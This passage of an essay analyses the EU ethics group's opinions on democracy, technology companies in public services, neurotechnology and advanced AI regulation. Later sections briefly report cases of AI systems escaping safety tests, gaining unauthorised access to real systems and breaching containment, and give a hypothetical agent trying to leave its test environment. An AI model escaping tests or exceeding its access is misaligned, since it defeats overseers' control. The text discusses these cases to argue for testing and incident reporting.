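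The Group concluded that consent no longer protects people well, because privacy policies are long and technical, and refusing them can mean losing access to news, communication or even healthcare. The Group wanted citizens to have a collective say in who uses data and who benefits. It also wanted basic services to remain open to people who refuse to have their lives turned into data, and asked policymakers to consider a "right to non-datafication". This is similar to the right not to be measured, which the Group had mentioned in 2018. Both times, the Group left open what the exceptions would be.

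The Group itself had reasons to want exceptions. It criticised the planned European Health Data Space for making anonymous data the main rule in research, because anonymising data removes some of their scientific value and researchers would already be working inside a secure system. The complaint is sensible, but it means that hospitals would hold detailed records on people and let others study them. The two positions are compatible only if patients can trust the rules on how their data are used, and the Group did not work out what those rules would be.

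### Technology companies in public services

The most original part of the Opinion concerns technology companies' moves into health, education and public administration, which the Group called "sphere transgressions", drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer accepts some inequality within a sphere of life, so an entrepreneur may be richer than others, but the money should not buy votes or better medical treatment. The Group applied this reasoning to companies that turn their dominance in software or data into influence over hospitals and schools, where they lack expertise and do not answer to the public as a ministry does. Tamar Sharon, a member of the Group, had developed this use of Walzer in her research.

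The point about expertise is weaker than the one about accountability, since a company can hire doctors more easily than it can become accountable. But hospitals have long bought scanners and drugs from private firms, so the Group needed to show how software differs. It described four harms.

The first is to privacy. In 2016 it emerged that DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, had obtained identifiable records on 1.6 million patients at three National Health Service (NHS) hospitals without the patients' explicit consent. The British data protection regulator found that the agreement to share the records broke the law.

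The same deal illustrates another harm, poor returns for the public. DeepMind used the records to develop an app that warned staff of patients at risk of acute kidney disease. The hospitals could use it free for five years, after which DeepMind could set a price. Taxpayers had paid for collecting the data and might then have had to pay for what DeepMind built with it. Google announced in 2021 that it would withdraw the app, so the price never became a problem.

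The Group also objected to private donors setting research priorities. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who carries a gene linked to Parkinson's disease, has put more than $1 billion into research on it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues accepted that the disease deserves attention but wanted public deliberation to set these priorities. The example only weakly supports their objection. If Brin's money adds to public funding, patients with other diseases lose only to the extent that researchers leave those diseases for Parkinson's. A case in which private money replaced a public budget would be stronger.

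The fourth harm, dependence, distinguishes software from a scanner. A hospital can replace one scanner with another maker's, but its cloud storage, operating systems and apps work together, so it is hard to replace one without replacing them all. Public bodies that rely on these systems may also lose the staff who could have built an alternative.

Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how dependence can arise without any misuse of data:

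1. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person.
2. Nearly all smartphones ran on Apple's or Google's operating system, so an app that did not work on both was of little use.
3. The two companies built a shared interface for such apps. It kept the data on people's phones, as leading privacy experts had recommended.
4. Many governments adopted it, and some redesigned apps that they had already started to build.

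Apple and Google had in effect decided which kind of contact tracing a health ministry could use, although nobody's privacy suffered and the data did not go to either company. France wanted central storage and unsuccessfully asked Apple to relax a restriction on Bluetooth. The example supports the Group's warning to policymakers against being "blind-sided by privacy". In the companies' defence, the European Parliament had also called for decentralised storage, so they enforced a standard that elected representatives supported. But if the companies had chosen a worse standard, voters could not have removed them.

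### Language models and unfinished laws

ChatGPT had been public for about half a year when the Group finished its work. Biller-Andorno and colleagues called the spread of large language models "a social experiment of extraordinary scale". They expected more misinformation, biased content, breaches of privacy and environmental harm. They also expected that putting such models into search engines would complicate content moderation, which companies already outsourced to poorly protected workers in Africa and Southeast Asia. As in 2018, the Group asked for a wide public deliberation, this time on whether such arrangements are desirable at all.

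The Group wrote that the technology has no intentionality, agency or capacity for meaning, and cannot be held accountable. It offered little argument for the first three claims beyond citations, a weakness shared with the 2018 Statement. Only the claim about accountability matters for policy. If a chatbot accuses a candidate of a made-up crime, the candidate needs a person or company to sue, regardless of what the chatbot understands.

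The Group welcomed the draft AI Act's duties on data, human supervision and comprehensible decisions, but objected that it placed hardly any duties on systems outside the high-risk class. It wanted clearer definitions, for example of bias, because without them private standards bodies would decide what the law required and the public would have no say. The Parliament had adopted its negotiating position on the Act six days earlier, so the Opinion came too late to shape that position. The final Act relies heavily on technical standards, so the Group's complaint about standards bodies still applies.

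The Group found a wider problem with overlapping EU laws. A company that handles personal data to build an AI system could be a "controller" under data protection law, a "data holder" under the Data Governance Act and a "developer" under the draft AI Act. Each role brings its own duties, and different authorities supervise them. The Group thought that companies often could not tell which duties applied to them, and that some duties conflicted.

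Its criticism of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is less convincing. The Group considered the focus on illegal content too narrow because lawful falsehoods can do as much damage. But the law also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, which can include lawful falsehoods. A broader duty to remove such falsehoods would also conflict with the Group's own warning, later in the Opinion, about well-meant efforts to silence dissent.

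### The seven recommendations

The Group addressed its recommendations to EU institutions, national governments and, in places, everyone:

1. Understand democracy as a social system that also protects its own preconditions, including health care, education and housing for all.
2. Teach digital, ethical and legal skills, include people at risk of exclusion, fund online platforms that do not feed on polarisation, and make regulation more coherent.
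3. Support civil society organisations and protect their role in public life.
4. Protect journalists, fund good journalism and fact-checking, and set up a simple way to report threats to democracy and the rule of law.
5. Build democratic values into technology through binding rules and design, and protect privacy in the wider sense.
6. Keep publicly funded innovation in the public sphere and public goods away from market dynamics, and agree on a fair division of profits before entering partnerships with technology companies.
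7. Make opposition to digital repression a more central part of EU diplomacy.

The advice on partnerships is the easiest to act on. Before sharing data, a hospital could insist on open-source software, an assessment of the effects on human rights and a share of later profits. The Group did not estimate how many companies would reject these terms. A single hospital has little bargaining power, so the terms would probably have to come from a government or from many hospitals acting together.

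### Does the thick conception settle too much?

People in democracies disagree about how far markets should provide housing, schooling and medical care. If keeping these goods away from markets is part of democracy, a party that wants more private provision looks like an opponent of democracy, even though it is only taking one side in an ordinary political dispute.

The Group did not address this objection directly, but parts of the Opinion suggest an answer. Biller-Andorno and colleagues described ethics as a source of legislative choices and a way to evaluate them, "not an alternative to them". They also wrote that people must keep developing the meaning of democracy through democratic processes. On this reading, the thick conception is an argument offered to voters, who may reject it.

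Even so, the definition is too broad. Kelsen's argument supports minority rights, and one can extend it to whatever people need to take part in politics, such as schooling and freedom from intimidation. But it does not show that the state must keep markets out of health care. The Netherlands and Switzerland are both democracies, and they provide nearly universal health cover through competing private insurers. The Group also demanded that everyone be able to get these goods regardless of their ability to pay. Its position would have been easier to defend if it had demanded only this and left the choice of provider to elections.

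### What later EU policy took up

The Commission presented its Defence of Democracy package in December 2023. Its main bill would require organisations that lobby in the EU on behalf of foreign governments to register and disclose their funding. The package also included two non-binding recommendations, one on elections and one on the participation of citizens and civil society. The second resembles the Group's advice, but the Opinion itself describes measures of this kind that the Commission had already planned. The Group had also warned that governments could abuse transparency rules to stifle civil society, and many organisations saw this danger in the bill.

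In 2024 the Group followed the Opinion with a Statement on authoritarian populism. In November 2025 the Commission presented its European Democracy Shield, with plans for a European network of fact-checkers, support for independent media and more civic education. These plans overlap with the Group's second, third and fourth recommendations, but media literacy and fact-checking had been part of EU policy against disinformation since 2018, so the overlap is not evidence of influence. Both initiatives concentrate on elections, public information and civic participation, and their main measures do not address the companies on which public hospitals and schools depend.

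## The 2026 statements on neurotechnology and on advanced AI

On 8 September 2026 the Group published a Statement on neurotechnology, meaning devices that record from or stimulate the nervous system. These range from implants that let paralysed people move a cursor to headbands marketed as improving concentration. Other bodies had already written about the risks to privacy and mental integrity. The Group examined the systems behind the devices in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, much as it had examined the companies behind public services in 2023.

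The Group called these systems *neuro-AI infrastructures*. They include devices, data pipelines, models and cloud services, as well as the business practices and institutions involved in collecting data about the nervous system, processing them with AI and reusing them. The Group thought that protecting each person's data was not enough, because such systems could infer hidden mental states, adapt to the user and shape thought through continuous feedback.

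Suppose a company sells a headband that measures electrical activity through the scalp and plays music to help people concentrate. Every buyer agrees to the use of their recordings, and the company trains a model on them. The model can then infer the mood of a new customer who contributed nothing to the training, and it will hardly change if one buyer withdraws consent. The headband also chooses each piece of music based on how the wearer's brain responded to the last one. Over months this may change what holds the wearer's attention, even if no recording leaks. Data protection law covers the recordings and some of the inferences, but it offers little protection against this influence on the wearer.

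The Group acknowledged that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and asked for governance proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities. That is sensible, but how strict the rules should be then depends heavily on which future capabilities one finds plausible. The Group compared the potential of neuro-AI with that of large language models, whose developers found most of their training text on the web. Brain recordings have to come from people wearing devices, so neuro-AI could progress much more slowly. The better argument for acting now is that rules are easier to introduce before hospitals and employers depend on the systems.

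era.gv.at's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations, which in short are:

1. Define data about the nervous system in EU data protection law, and protect both the data and the inferences drawn from them.
2. Develop any "brain foundation models" (large models trained on brain data and adaptable to many tasks) and related infrastructure responsibly.
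3. Protect people from disproportionate control when such data or inferences affect important decisions about them.
4. Build European capacity to govern the infrastructures in the public interest.
5. Check whether existing EU law is fit for neuro-AI.

Protecting inferences is probably the most useful of these, because an employer who wants to know whether a driver is tired needs only that inference, not the recording. The legal check would also reveal gaps. Recital 29 of the AI Act mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation, but the Act's ban on manipulation depends on significant harm, and a slow shift in someone's attention might never meet that threshold.

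### A statement by two advisory bodies

The Group turned to AI as a whole on 16 November 2026, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, written with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The advisors give the EU institutions independent guidance based on scientific evidence. They work alongside a consortium that gathers expertise from more than 100 European institutions, according to ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*. Their earlier advice on AI, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), supported its use in science.

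DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission described a joint statement as an unusual step. The two bodies normally do different jobs, one assessing evidence and the other values, but decisions about advanced AI need both. For example, scientists can assess whether a test detects a dangerous ability, but how much of the remaining danger people should accept is a question of values. A joint statement may, however, make it harder for readers to tell which claims rest on evidence and which on values.

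The advisers argued that traditional guard rails are no longer enough because AI is exceptional in how fast it develops and how much of life it affects. AI systems are becoming more capable and need less human direction, and people, companies and governments increasingly depend on them.

The AI Act's history supports the point about speed. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so Parliament and Council had to add one. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect only in August 2028. That is seven years after the proposal, and the technology changes every few months.

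The Group's language has also changed. In 2018 it put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it held that only persons are autonomous. The joint statement drops the quotation marks and refers to "operationally autonomous" systems in the body and "highly autonomous" deployments in the abstract. "Operationally" preserves some of the old distinction because it describes how a system works without implying anything about its moral standing. The new wording is an improvement because the case for safeguards no longer depends on the claim that no machine could ever govern itself.

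### Keeping existing law strong

In the abstract, the advisers recommended that the EU avoid compromising existing legislation, enforce the AI Act effectively and keep updating its rules. By then the legislators had already amended the Act once. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The timetable is now as follows:

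| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; duties to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
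| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a "sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The Omnibus's delay affects people, even though it removes no duty from the Act and so could be said to compromise nothing. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant in early 2027, the Act will not yet have required the company that made it to make human oversight possible. That duty, in Article 14, is the provision with the best-documented link to the Group's 2018 advice.

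Besides the delay, the Omnibus introduced the ninth ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* describes as covering "nudification" apps. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gave more enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. A practical reason for the delay was that the two European standards bodies in charge missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the official technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

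The recommendation will have succeeded if the 2027 and 2028 dates hold and authorities then inspect systems and fine offenders. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have a good argument for another postponement. The advisers warned against giving in to "external pressures", but they did not name those pressures in the abstract or say there whether the Omnibus had been a mistake.

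### The case for lighter rules

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that complicated and overlapping rules hold back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until policymakers better understood their drawbacks. On 30 November 2026, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

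Some critics think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time, because any excessive duties will still be excessive in December 2027.

The advisers reply that only dangerous uses need to slow down. They accept that lower-risk applications may progress faster and expect a proportionate approach to make responsible innovation possible. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, goes further in its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), calling for faster deployment with trustworthiness as Europe's selling point.

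This answers a general complaint about regulation better than it answers Raposo, who objects to the high-risk rules themselves. Whether those rules are worth their cost depends on how many wrongful rejections or accidents they prevent and how much companies pay to comply. The advisers' abstract gives no estimate of either.

The argument about competition with America and China is weaker. The high-risk rules mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so postponing them does little to help a European company train a leading model. The rules for general-purpose models do affect that company, but they also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers, which is a reason to help small ones.

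### Matching the pace to the danger

The advisers asked for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The AI Act defines high risk largely by what a system is for, so the other two criteria would cover more deployments. For example, an AI agent that runs a shop's email and payments may act with little supervision and still fall outside every high-risk category.

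Reversibility is hard to judge in advance. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. A tax office can switch off an AI system overnight, but if it has dismissed the people who used to do the work, it cannot quickly return to doing the work without it. An engineer could identify the problem with the weights, but no test of the software would reveal the tax office's problem, because it depends on staffing plans.

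In their abstract, the advisers did not say who decides whether a deployment is hard to reverse. The developer knows the system best but gains from an early release. The Commission is another candidate, because Article 7 of the AI Act lets it add uses to the high-risk list and requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can correct or reverse its outcomes. But it can only add uses within areas already on the list. The article also concerns single outcomes, whereas the advisers wrote about deployments. For example, a bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan even when it can no longer work without the software that refused it.

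To carry out the recommendation, the EU would need written criteria, someone outside the company with the power to delay a deployment, and a decision on how much risk is acceptable. The advisers called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" but also asked for proportionate rules. Proportionate rules allow some risk when the benefit is large enough, so the two demands conflict unless "absolute" refers to a minimum level of safety, which the abstract does not specify.

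The advisers also wanted to match the pace of development to the danger, but the EU has less power over that pace. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and a company in California can train a model without ever offering it in Europe.

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. They asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

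The call was more definite about testing than the advisers' abstract, but the United States, China, Britain and France, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign it. Commission President von der Leyen signed the call eight weeks before the joint statement appeared, so a Commission proposal for mandatory testing now would not show that its advisers had persuaded it.

### Evaluating models independently of their makers

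The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies, or the countries, that develop them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access to a model to evaluate it. To use that power well, the Commission needs engineers, computing capacity and tests that developers have not trained their models to pass.

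Part of the expertise comes from the AI Act's Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the Panel's 60 experts in June 2026, along with a 174-member Advisory Forum drawn from universities, industry and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Panel gives opinions on models, their large-scale risks and ways to test them, and can alert the AI Office to a danger.

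After a special meeting on 9 October, the Panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office briefed the Panel on 23 November about the Office's first enforcement actions.

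These requests are useful, but they also show how much the EU still depends on AI companies. A regulator that asks a company to list its failures has to trust the company to have noticed them and to report them fully. A European laboratory that tested a model itself and published results the developer could not veto would be a better sign of independence. The abstract names no institution, budget or deadline for building such a laboratory.

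The advisers pair this aim with "technological sovereignty" and fewer strategic dependencies, but one goal can be achieved without the other. Europe could test American models well without owning a leading model. If it did own one, the evaluators would need to be as independent of its European maker as of the American ones.

France, which had not signed the September call, published the more cooperative *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 9 November 2026). In it, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. It is sensible to involve developers because they know things about their models that nobody else does. But if they also help choose the tests, the EU will still need people who can tell when a test is too easy.

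### Learning from incidents and near misses

The last recommendation is for a safety system with continuous monitoring, independent evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation. The advisers wanted people to learn from near misses as well as failures, as people in aviation do. Pilots report mistakes that hurt nobody, and EU law generally protects them from punishment for honest errors so that investigators can fix a fault before it kills someone.

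The AI Act is less suited to this because it defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the attempt may not legally count as a serious incident, though other developers would benefit from hearing about it.

A working system would need a definition of a near miss and a place to report it. In their abstract, the advisers don't specify either, or whether reporting should be compulsory and the reports public. The choice of recipient is important because the AI Office investigates companies for breaking the Act, so a company that tells it about a near miss may be handing over evidence against itself. Some companies might respond by looking less carefully for near misses. A separate body could collect reports and share the lessons, as air accident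 investigators do, but it would have to pass on the worst cases. Otherwise, companies could use it to avoid penalties.

### Whose agency?

The joint statement has "human agency" in its title. DG Humana, an American nonprofit concerned with technology and human dignity, asks whether this means the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person the system acts on. Its example is a housing office where a tool ranks applicants. A clerk sees a one-line reason beside each name and may change any applicant's rank, but has forty minutes to review two hundred names.

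That is twelve seconds for each applicant. The clerk has the formal power to intervene but almost no chance to use it well, and may still be blamed for a bad ranking. More time and better information would restore some of the clerk's agency but give the applicant none, since the applicant could still have no way to correct a mistake or explain unusual circumstances. The office that runs the tool keeps its freedom to act in either case.

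With a neuro-AI headband, the wearer both operates the device and feels its effects, so nobody else is watching on the wearer's behalf. If the device gradually changes what the wearer wants, asking whether they are satisfied will not reveal the problem.

The advisers called for "meaningful human oversight", whereas the Group had written of meaningful human *control* in 2018. Oversight mainly concerns the clerk. The 2018 Statement had also concluded from human dignity that people must be able to take part in matters that concern them, a requirement that protects the applicant more directly. Article 86 of the AI Act partly meets this requirement by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. But an applicant who learns from the explanation that the tool used an old address would still need someone with the time and authority to change the ranking.
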